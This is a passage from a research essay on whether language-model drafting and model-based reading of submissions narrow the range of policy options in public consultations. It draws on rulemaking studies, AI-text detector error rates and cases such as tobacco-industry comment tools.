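The study is also a reason to be cautious about the higher ratings in Arsenault and Kreps's experiment. Raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be much better, by 0.96 standard deviations, but those petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a single comment. Well-written petitions had tended to do better before the tool arrived, but afterwards good writing predicted success less strongly and sometimes predicted failure. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have been superficial, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have cared less about promoting text they had not written. If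 officials react as petition readers did, a polished letter will help a newcomer less once everyone can send one.

### Whose content the letter carries

The main objection to the access argument is that more authors may not produce more options if the model supplies the content. A model can raise points that no commenter made, but it lacks details of people's daily lives, such as when a cleaner's bus leaves. When Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write comments from the official documents, only 0.8% of its claims drew on lived experience, compared with 5.8% in real comments. If newcomers ask a model for a comment and submit it unchanged, officials will hear from more people but learn little of what those people know.

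Defenders of drafting help reply that writers can supply their own facts and use the model only for form, as in the second Brookings fireworks prompt, where the writer gives the reason. Some evidence suggests that help with wording can leave opinions unchanged. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's suggested rephrasings improved conversations between political opponents without shifting their policy views. But those people already had something to say, and someone who starts from a blank page leaves the model more to fill in. Brookings asked early on whether such tools would draw out real personal stories or fake them.

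Form and content are also hard to separate in a submission. Farina and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Cuéllar in which officials who write rules named five features of a comment worth taking seriously. Such a comment distinguishes the regulation from the underlying law, shows an understanding of that law, proposes an explicit change, gives at least one example or argument, and adds legal, policy or factual background. A model given the official documents can supply the legal parts, and the cleaner can supply the example.

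However, the explicit change is the policy option, and her story may not contain one. She knows that she cannot get home by bus, but she may not have thought about whether she wants night buses, an exemption or a later start to the charge. A model that turns her story into a proper comment will have to pick one, and it will probably pick a common one. Officials would then receive a new claim attached to a familiar option. If she does not understand the proposal well, she is also unlikely to notice that another request would have served her better.

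Arsenault and Kreps's experiment cannot show whether the model supplied the content or only improved the form. Participants' comments got better but their understanding did not, which could happen if the model polished their own points or added points they did not fully understand. A third group, allowed to use the model only to edit a finished comment, would help separate these explanations, as would counting the different changes each group asked for.

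## The case that institutions decide which options count

On the institutional view, officials matter more than drafting tools because they settle most of the options before consultation opens and decide afterwards which replies to act on. A night worker's request for later buses may change nothing, even if the letter is clear and well argued. Respondents to the London consultation proposed evening charging and a higher charge on heavy vehicles, but the Mayor's decision included neither.

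Some invented numbers illustrate this. In the earlier example, a hundred independent authors had an 87% chance of proposing a charge by weight, and heavy use of a model that omits the idea cut that chance to 45%. If officials seriously consider only one such proposal in ten, the chance that they consider a charge by weight falls from 8.7% to 4.5%. Restoring the authors' independence would recover about four percentage points. Persuading officials to consider every proposal would raise the chance to 45%, even if the authors kept using the same model.

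### What officials settle before consultation

A US agency begins work on a rule long before it publishes a proposal. Open Casebook's law school text *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* tells future public-interest lawyers to expect other stakeholders to push their own initiatives at that stage. By the time the public sees a draft, the agency has usually chosen among the main alternatives. Courts also require a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so an agency that wants to switch to a very different option may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

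The text of a proposal often changes considerably before the final rule, though. Leahey (2026) counted the separate instructions in US rules, such as a duty to file a report, and reported the result in his title, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. In DOCKET, the dataset that Spangher and colleagues built, about 49% of proposed provisions reached the final rule unchanged, 8% reached it with changes and 43% disappeared. Yet Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped fewer than 2% of the obligations it had proposed.

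These studies cover different agencies and years, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from how researchers decide whether a rewritten sentence still states the same obligation. When Fan and Yao required an obligation to stay in the same numbered section, the share they classed as substantively modified rose from 27% to 62%. All of these figures measure changes to obligations, not to policy options. For example, an agency that doubles the time allowed for a report has changed an obligation but still requires the report.

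### Why a thousand copies may count once

US agencies must answer significant comments under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) explains in a guide to commenting that agencies need to answer only distinct arguments and need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. Under these rules, a thousand model-drafted letters with the same objection count for about as much as one, and a single letter with a different objection should still get its own answer. Many similar letters would take up staff time but would not by themselves remove a rare option from consideration.

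The duty to answer comments has limits in practice. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) warns that an agency action that bypasses the proper process may have effects, such as delaying industry's compliance deadlines, before any court rules against it.

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argued in 2011 that agencies should take individuals' comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. According to Spangher and colleagues, she also accepted that agencies find it hard to engage with individuals' scattered concerns. If she is right, copies of a comment matter as evidence of how many people care, though a thousand copies still contain only one option.

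Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, examined mass comment campaigns, computer-generated comments and comments submitted under false names. They saw no crisis for US regulation and knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm. They recommended that agencies use low- and high-tech measures to limit the costs, and suggested that the technology behind such comments could also help officials analyse them. But they wrote before ChatGPT's release, when few people had software that could write a fluent new comment on request.

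Software usually groups copies by shared wording. Spangher and colleagues used a method called MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two texts have in common. If two letters each contain 100 such runs and share 80 of them, they have 120 different runs between them, and their similarity is 80/120, or 67%. The researchers grouped comments above a chosen level of similarity, which reduced 10.8 million comments to 7.9 million groups. The 424 largest groups held a fifth of all the comments, and one of them, about national monuments, contained roughly 98,000.

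Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that MinHash misses the kind of campaign Brookings warned about, in which a model rewords a letter for each sender. An agency using similar software would have more text to read and might overestimate how many people wrote independently.

### Information capture

In a 2010 article that both Spangher and colleagues and Tran and colleagues discuss, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which well-resourced groups gain control over what an agency works on by submitting large amounts of technical and legal material in a form the agency must address. If she is right, the range of options depends mostly on who can pay for lawyers and economists.

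The comments in DOCKET fit the first part of this account. Individuals sent about 7.7 million of them, compared with 164,000 from industry and 4,000 from law firms. But scientific or technical evidence was the main concern in 15% of industry's comments and only 0.2% of individuals'. Individuals wrote most often about the environment (35%) and public health (20%). Industry's focus on costs suits the cost-benefit reviews that a presidential order requires for major rules, and law firms' arguments about legal authority are of a kind that is risky for agencies to ignore.

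Spangher and colleagues say these data confirm Wagner's theory. The data show that organised groups argue in terms agencies must address, but they don't show that agencies give those groups what they want. Part of the contrast arises because groups comment on different rules. The average distance between groups' sets of concerns was 0.18 within the same rulemaking and 0.42 across rulemakings, where 0 means the sets are identical.

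Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture in 2,664 longer comments on US AI policy. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. However, trade associations often represent companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave legal citations to them. Tran and colleagues could not measure how any of these citations affected regulators, and they note that AI companies have other ways to influence policy, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress.

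### How often comments change rules

To trace comments into final rules, Spangher and colleagues had language models split every rule into provisions, every comment into claims and every agency reply into responses. Software then converted these texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and retrieved the claims closest to each provision or response. A small model trained for the task scored each pair, and GPT-5 mini made the final judgement on all but the lowest-scoring pairs.

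They tested the method on a 2017 proceeding about internet regulation, in which the Federal Communications Commission had cited individual comments in its replies. The method recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links. In another test on the same proceeding, the judging model agreed with the known links 67% of the time. Agreement rose to 96% after the researchers added to its instructions that an agency's reply can address opponents of a position as well as supporters.

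The matching covers far fewer than the total of 42.3 million comments. About 30.6 million of those went to the Federal Communications Commission, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet run the full matching on them. Of the 11.7 million comments from the main federal website, about 8.3 million had usable text. The small scoring model also did very badly for six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, though the test data for each contained at most 25 true matches.

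The shares of adopted wording, 10.8% for modified provisions and 26% for added ones, come from GPT-5 mini's judgements on 1,000 sampled claims that the method had already matched to a provision in a final rule. In a further 11.8% and 32% of cases, respectively, the agency addressed the concern in its own words. Most comments are never matched to a provision, so these shares don't apply to comments as a whole. In the 558 rulemakings that Spangher and colleagues used to test models, the method linked only 6.5% of comments to any agency response.

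Adopted wording is also weak evidence that a comment introduced an option. In one of the clearest cases in the sample, the Federal Aviation Administration had proposed a restricted area of airspace. A commenter noted that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year and argued that a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited it to 36 days a year. The agency used the commenter's number but not the proposed alternative, and the number may have come from the agency's own plans.

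The reader who confirmed 80% of the adoption labels also found borrowed wording in most of the 19 cases that GPT-5 mini had not labelled as adoption. Either the model missed a lot of borrowing, or the reader, who saw the shared words highlighted, was too easily persuaded.

Other studies find that comments have less influence. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. *When Will They Listen?*, which covers rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters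 raised. They made changes in response to more than half of the requests for clearer language, but significantly less often in response to comments on substance.

Of these studies, Fan and Yao's audit of the EPA is the hardest to reconcile with a strong role for comments. They matched 70,075 comments from 2010 to 2022 to 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 rulemakings. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6%. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five comments addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Within a single rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval (0.83 to 2.87) included 1, which would mean no difference. Rules that attract many comments may be ones that change a lot anyway.

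Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations that drew some opposition and 68% of those that drew some support. Even if it had revised all 684 obligations that commenters addressed, nearly nine-tenths of its revisions would still have been to obligations that no one commented on. Fan and Yao suggest other possible causes of the revisions, including White House review, the agency's own reconsideration, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

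However, their method could understate the role of comments. They considered only pairs of comments and obligations with fairly similar text, and did not measure how many real matches this missed. A broad objection to a rule might also lead the EPA to rewrite dozens of obligations that the comment never mentioned.

Fan and Yao conclude that inequality begins before the agency responds, because people differ in their ability to find and contest the obligations that affect them. The access argument could still hold, since a model that helped a resident find the one paragraph in a 200-page proposal that affects her street might help her more than one that improved her writing.

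### When officials use models to read submissions

Summarising can remove a rare option without any obvious mistake. Suppose five of 5,000 responses on a congestion charge ask for charging by vehicle weight. A model that sorts responses by theme might file them under "larger vehicles", which is correct but omits the request. A second step might then write a paragraph on each theme, covering mainly the most common points. Officials would learn that respondents were worried about larger vehicles, but might never learn that anyone had proposed charging by weight.

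*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether language models favour common views when they summarise opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Some of this is unavoidable in a short summary, and a person who holds a minority view is not necessarily proposing a rare option.

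In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve the diversity of arguments in a set of comments, which they call representational validity. They gave four models 1,260 comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock in order to accept food benefits. The models were good at telling supporters from opponents, matching human labels in 92% to 97% of the comments checked. But when the models could name the main argument in their own words, the average number of themes ranged from 137 to 237 across models, and the four rarely agreed on a comment's theme. The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up.

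| How the four models classified a comment | Own themes | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The fixed list increased agreement, but the models still matched the human labels for themes only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. A fixed list is also a poor way to find new options, because an idea the experts did not anticipate has no category of its own.

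In one comment in the study, a convenience store worker asked the government not to require stores to keep a set number of units of each product on display at all times, because perishable food would spoil. The models' first labels for the comment were "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, from two models, "small business impact". All are reasonable, but none includes the change the worker wanted. The instructions called for very short labels, so officials who want to know about options would do better to ask a model to list each requested change.

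It is unclear whether models lose more than human staff do. The UK officials whom Colson and Geeson studied already worked from two- or three-line entries. In a further test on 40 comments, Najera and colleagues' human reader changed 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions, and nine of the new labels expressed ideas that no model had offered at first. This is some reason to keep people involved, though the evidence comes from one reader and one proposal. Combining several models may also help less than it seems to. If the models that read submissions share blind spots with the models that draft those submissions, an option could get lost at both stages.

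### Canada's AI strategy consultation

Canada used language models to process its 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy, as news outlets reported. The responsible department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), describes the method in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). During October 2025, more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. ISED used survey software and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the submissions and identify common themes, which is a narrower task than writing the summary. At least two of the four, GPT-5 nano and Gemini Flash, were small, cheap models.

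According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, ISED said that people reviewed the work at several stages and that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it defined success.

A 90% success rate is weak evidence that the models classify rare options correctly. Suppose 60 of the 64,600 responses proposed the same unusual measure. If the models misclassified all 60, the success rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer who checked 500 responses at random would have only about a 37% chance of seeing any of them.

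Outsiders can at least look for such losses because the government published the full data file. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used the file to count how often submissions mentioned each topic, and found that the public was divided. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted its own classification, the minister's office pointed to the published summary and data. A keyword count can also miss topics, because it finds only those someone thought to search for.

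Officials can also narrow the range of options without a model. The consultation included 32 reports from a task force of 28 experts, and the law professor Geist (2026) found that the government's summary omitted many of the experts' candid proposals and presented hard choices as balanced ones. ISED describes using its models on the public's responses, so people may well have made the cuts to the experts' proposals. The timetable also mattered. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public got no extension beyond the original month, and that short deadlines favour those with time and resources.

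In an earlier Canadian case, staff used Microsoft Copilot to help compile and synthesise online submissions from 2024, according to Treasury Board of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*. In the United States, Najera and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot at the Department of Health and Human Services that relied on people to review a model's analysis of public comments.

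### Where the three views part

The effect of drafting tools depends largely on how many submissions they draft. If only ten of the hundred authors in the earlier example used the model that omits charging by weight, the chance that somebody proposes it would be about 84%, compared with 87% if all hundred wrote independently. The tools could then do little harm in that consultation, and little good unless those ten would otherwise have submitted nothing.

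Even if many submissions are model-drafted, they would narrow the range of options only if models gave different authors the same proposals and left out options people would have raised themselves. Models could widen the range instead if they suggested different options to different authors, or options few people think of.

People who expect drafting help from language models to widen the range of policy recommendations assume that writers will keep their own positions rather than simply accept the familiar options a model suggests.

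The institutional view depends on whether officials notice and weigh options that appear in only one or two submissions. The American studies counted adopted wording, cited comments and revised obligations, but did not follow rare options from submission to decision. If officials usually consider such options, they would probably have considered those lost in drafting. If they seldom do, more varied submissions will make little difference until officials change how they read them.

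## How much policy text is drafted with language models

Nobody has measured what share of all submissions language models draft. Researchers can estimate it by surveying the people who write policy advice or by running detectors, which are programs that look for signs of model-written text. Survey results depend on who answers and what they are willing to admit, and most surveys cover the use of AI for any task, not just drafting. Detectors miss some model-written text, especially after a writer has reworked it, and they flag some text that people wrote. They also cannot show whether a model supplied the policy options or only tidied the sentences.

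### What policy researchers report

The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a US professional body, ran a survey from 29 April to 20 May 2026. *2026 AI Survey Results* (2026) reports that 84% of the 322 respondents had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for research or policy analysis in the past year, and about two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly. But APPAM circulated the survey on social media and accepted answers from non-members, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. The question also covered much more than drafting, so a researcher who once asked ChatGPT to explain a statistical test would count the same as one who has it write every brief.

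On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026), which covers think tanks around the world, also puts AI adoption at 84%. Its early findings list writing assistance, note-taking, transcription and research support among the common uses. The 84% seems to be the share of organisations that use AI at all, which can be high even if few of their staff do. If every think tank had 20 analysts and one analyst in ten used a model, about 88% of think tanks would have at least one user.

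A May 2026 study of UK think tanks found that generative AI played a rather insignificant role in policy analysis. The study invited 554 analysts and researchers at 94 think tanks to complete a survey, and eight people gave longer interviews. Analysts used models for menial tasks and to publicise finished work. People still came up with the ideas and policies, with only some support from models.

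The fieldwork may be much older than the publication date. *Artificial intelligence and think tanks impact on policy analysis*, apparently an earlier paper from the same research, gives Bard as an example of generative AI, and Google dropped that name in February 2024. If the answers are that old, they describe much weaker models than APPAM's respondents were using.

All three results could be true even without the difference in dates, because most policy researchers might use a model for something while few let it choose their recommendations. The UK study is the most relevant to whether models narrow the options, because its questions covered developing ideas. Its weakness is that analysts may not notice, or may not want to admit, that an idea came from a model. Many also lack rules on what to disclose. In APPAM's survey, 38% said their institution had no formal rules on AI, and 91% wanted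 clearer standards for disclosing its use in research.

None of these surveys covers the residents, shopkeepers and small charities who respond to consultations. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research by Iscenko and colleagues, who classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as help with government interaction. That category could include benefit claims as well as letters about policy.

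### How detectors work and how they err

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, used a detector simple enough to follow by hand. They took 1,400 pre-ChatGPT texts from each of the UK and Swedish parliaments. A language model summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary, as a politician might ask it to do with a few key points. They trained the detector to tell the originals from the imitations.

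The software gives a weight to each word and pair of words. A word that appears 30 times in the model's texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the software adds up the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant. If the total is zero or more, it labels the text as model-written.

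Even an accurate detector can mislead when few texts are model-written. Suppose it catches 90% of model-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and officials run it on 10,000 submissions. The outcome depends on how many of them a model really wrote:

| Model-written submissions | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 52% |
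| 500 (5%) | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 70 | 3% |

In the first row, the detector flags 1.9% of submissions, nearly double the true share. If officials discarded the flagged submissions, they would lose more written by people than by a model.

Researchers can correct the total if they know both error rates. If *f* is the share of texts flagged, *p* the share of human texts wrongly flagged and *d* the share of model-written texts caught, the true share of model-written texts is (*f* − *p*)/(*d* − *p*). In the first row, this gives (1.89% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 1%. The correction does not show which flagged letters were false alarms.

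Texts from before ChatGPT are convenient for estimating *p*, since almost any flag among them must be wrong. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports results from running Open Pangram, a version of the commercial detector Pangram, on nearly half a million webpages. The detector flagged about 0.9% of 2021 pages on .org sites, which many think tanks use, and 0.3% on .gov sites. By January 2026 the shares were 4.6% and 0.8%. False alarms could account for about a fifth of the recent flags on .org and two-fifths of those on .gov, though the .gov figure rests on only about five flagged pages. These samples also include old pages, so the share of newly written pages that models drafted must be higher.

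Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language, so false positives may fall more heavily on them. These people also have much to gain from drafting help, and a consultation that discarded flagged responses could shut out some of the newcomers whom that help might bring in.

### Parliamentary and government documents

Suvanto and colleagues applied their detector to 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions in the Swedish Parliament. They classified each text as a whole, then counted the texts with at least one paragraph that looked model-written. In the Swedish figures below, each year refers to the parliamentary session ending in that year.

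| Year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The whole-text figures are more reliable than the paragraph figures. In the earliest period for each country, the detector flagged only one complete text, which must have been a false alarm. The paragraph method gives each text many chances to trigger a false alarm. A UK statement has about 12 paragraphs, so if the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of paragraphs, it would flag 2.4% of statements, the rate for 2021. The rate rose to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT only came out on 30 November of that year, so changes in subject or style can raise it even when no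 one uses a language model.

The jump in the UK's whole-text rate to 2.1% in 2026 is tentative, because the data stop in April and the figure probably represents about half a dozen statements. Sweden's increase is steadier and rests on many more texts. It also matters more for policy options, since a Swedish motion is a member's proposal to parliament. Suvanto and colleagues searched all the texts for the names of popular models and related terms, and found no text that disclosed using a model.

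In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on about 3,000 documents from four US and six Chinese official sources. Pangram splits a document into short passages and classifies each one, so their results are shares of text, while the parliamentary figures are shares of documents. In 2021 the flagged share was close to zero everywhere. In the first four months of 2026 it averaged 5% across the US sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% across the Chinese ones (2% to 12%).

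The American average combines two sources with clear signs of AI writing and two with none. Pangram flagged 10% of the text in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, and 8% in news from DARPA, the US military research agency. It found no sign of AI writing in news from the White House science office or in documents about AI in the Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed and final rules. In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, had one of the highest shares (13%).

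Only five of the 2026 documents came from the science office. Even if models had drafted 30% of its releases, a sample of five would include none of those about 17% of the time. The Federal Register result is stronger because it covers 86 documents from that year. If models had detectably drafted 5% of them, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. Atkinson and O'Bryan received a grant from Pangram, and they note that little independent evidence exists on how well its detector works in Chinese.

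These studies show that officials and politicians have begun to use models for published documents. Models could draft a much higher or lower share of submissions to governments, since the people who write those have different skills, deadlines and motives.

### Responses to single consultations

A few groups have run AI-text detectors on the responses to particular consultations, and their estimates of the AI-generated share range from about 1% to 35%. The lowest comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that the AI model Claude wrote from the institute's data. The detector Pangram checked all 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites. It classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found traces of AI in the other 11. Most of these comments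 came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations.

One of the mixed comments came from the satellite company Embratel. Pangram gave the opening sections, on matters such as foreign ownership, scores of 4% or less, while most of the later sections scored above 50%. The post suggests that lawyers wrote the substantive parts and used a model for routine passages. However, the highest score, 79%, went to a five-point proposal for changing how satellite operators report their orbits. If that score is right, a model helped write the part of the comment that contained policy options. The score could also be a false alarm, since a neat numbered list looks like a model's work even when a person writes it.

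A much higher estimate comes from a 2025 US Department of Education consultation on student aid. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, reports that Originality.ai's detector flagged 215 of 707 comments as AI-written. She is a marketing director at the company, which sells the detector, and she gives no false-positive rate. Still, false positives could explain the whole result only if the detector wrongly flagged about 30% of human comments. The 707 exclude comments of fewer than 100 words. If models wrote none of those, the share of all 1,124 comments would be 19%.

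Lambert concludes that AI-written comments were concentrated on the subjects most important to the policy, because 84% of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility. That conclusion does not follow without the same figure for the unflagged comments, which may have mentioned eligibility just as often.

The largest count concerns the European Commission's 2026 consultation on stricter tobacco rules, which drew over 80,000 responses. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran more than 65,000 of them through the AI-text detector Pangram. Pangram flagged 35% overall and 71% of the 786 Dutch responses as almost certainly written entirely by AI (Torbidoni, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*, 2026).

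Many of these came from a tool that the tobacco company Philip Morris had set up. People reached it by scanning a code on posters in tobacco shops, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026). The tool asked them multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text for the Commission. Users could choose what mattered to them from eleven options, only one of which favoured stricter rules, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The French campaign group adds that in at least 50 cases the tool inserted an argument against regulation that the user had not selected. Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and had full control over what they sent. British American Tobacco used a similar tool, according to a Dutch parliamentary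 motion, Synhaeve's *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026).

This is strong evidence that model-drafted responses can make up a large part of a consultation, but weak evidence about how many people use a model on their own initiative. A company chose the menu of arguments, so the responses would share claims even if the model had no tendency to repeat them. This is close to the reworded letter campaign that Brookings warned about. Use was also high on the petition site Change.org after it showed its users a drafting tool, which suggests that making a tool prominent can raise use considerably.

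The two extremes affect rare options quite differently. In the earlier example of a hundred authors, the chance that somebody proposes charging cars by weight was 87% without models. If 35 of the authors relied on a model that leaves the idea out, the chance would fall to about 73%. If the share relying on it matched the rate of fully AI-generated comments in the two American communications proceedings, the chance would be about 86%.

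Detectors reveal little about what respondents asked a model to do, but some respondents have accidentally shown this by pasting their entire conversation with ChatGPT into their submission. *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* (2025), by Global Research, a firm that analyses consultation responses, describes cases where ChatGPT had expanded one-line requests into several paragraphs, sometimes adding details the person had never mentioned. The firm's analysts say they see such submissions more and more often, but give no count. They are confident they can spot them, but the evidence on this ability is mixed. Studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite found that people recognise model-written text at about chance level, while one that Atkinson and O'Bryan cite found that frequent ChatGPT users are good at it.

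### Fraud and rising volume

Model-drafted comments, automated submissions and comments under false names are different things, though news reports often treat them as one problem. A program can submit thousands of copies of a text that a person wrote, and a resident who drafts a letter with a model may be entirely honest.

In late 2023 the UK government consulted on banning tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and restricting vapes. It received 118,756 responses and excluded 90,835 of them, about three-quarters, as fraudulent. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains how officials identified these responses. The data did not fit the path a person would have followed through the online form, many responses were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

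The government said the duplicate responses to the smoking bill consultation came from bots (automated programs) and did not mention language models. Nearly three years later, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) attributed them to artificial intelligence. The published evidence shows that the responses were submitted automatically, but not that a language model drafted them. If anything, the duplicates suggest that one did not, because a model could easily have varied the text.

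More than 20,000 emails reached the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, before its board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against a rule to phase out gas appliances. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that journalists, campaigners and officials came to suspect that an AI platform had helped generate the emails. The agency examined language patterns and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment.

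If these five were typical, the true share of false names could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may well not be typical, because people who never wrote to the agency have more reason to reply when asked about an email they don't recognize. The evidence suggests that some people's names were used without their consent, but it does not show how many, or who or what wrote the emails. The agency did not conclude that they were AI-generated.

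The case led a state senator to propose a law that would let California agencies ignore feedback generated by AI. An agency that used a detector to apply the law would face the base-rate problem, and could also ignore real residents who had used a model for help with wording.

A large response to a consultation can also arouse suspicion without good evidence of fraud. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion piece hostile to tobacco control, discusses an earlier EU consultation on tobacco taxes that drew 18,480 responses. A consultancy alleged that the industry was behind thousands of them, and a Commission official suspected coordination. Journalists at Clearing the Air, a website about less harmful forms of nicotine, then analysed the texts and found little repetition and no suspicious bursts of submissions. This is reasonable evidence against simple bots, but it doesn't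 rule out drafting by language models, which can produce varied text. Consultations also attracted huge volumes of similar text well before ChatGPT. By the journalists' count, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 consultation on corporate governance came through copy-and-paste forms set up by campaign groups.

Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs that AI is increasing the volume of text that governments receive. They used language models to help search for surges in demand in 12 countries, and considered 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made submitting easier, demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Of these, 27% involved channels such as consultations and freedom of information requests, and the rest involved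 public services and courts.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues argue that for any other explanation to be true, many separate bodies must have made the same mistake. But officials read the same news about AI, so their explanations may not be independent, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers say their method does not support causal claims or estimates of how common the problem is. They included only cases that somebody had already blamed on AI, so the sample doesn't show how often demand rose for other reasons or how often people used models without anyone noticing.

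Officials can also receive more text without hearing from anyone new, if the same people write more. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, while their number had risen in 60%. In German social courts, some letters ran to over 4,000 pages.

Governments' reactions may affect the range of options more than the extra text does. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to an energy consultation based on their internet addresses, and both German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches. Dismissing a batch is harmless if it contains only copies, but an unusual proposal that merely resembles the others would be discarded too. In British consultations on local development plans, officials used AI tools to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments. Such analysis can miss rare options, just as summaries can.

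## Whether different models make the same proposals

Even heavy use of models would do little to narrow the range of policy options if ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave different answers, and each gave a new answer to every user. Researchers have compared models with people on newspaper debates and US regulations, and models with one another on Swedish election issues. They mostly measured arguments and claims, only some of which contain a policy option.

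Earlier research had found that models make writing more alike. Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar across authors and less varied in content, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026). Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that AI help made individual writers more creative but their work as a whole less varied. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) cites their study alongside evidence that models trained on human feedback are especially likely to produce a narrow range of answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave models open-ended requests and found that each model repeated itself and that different models resembled one another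 even more strongly, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) recounts. Much of this work did not give people and models the same task, so it could not show which human arguments models leave out.

### Five models in 256 debates

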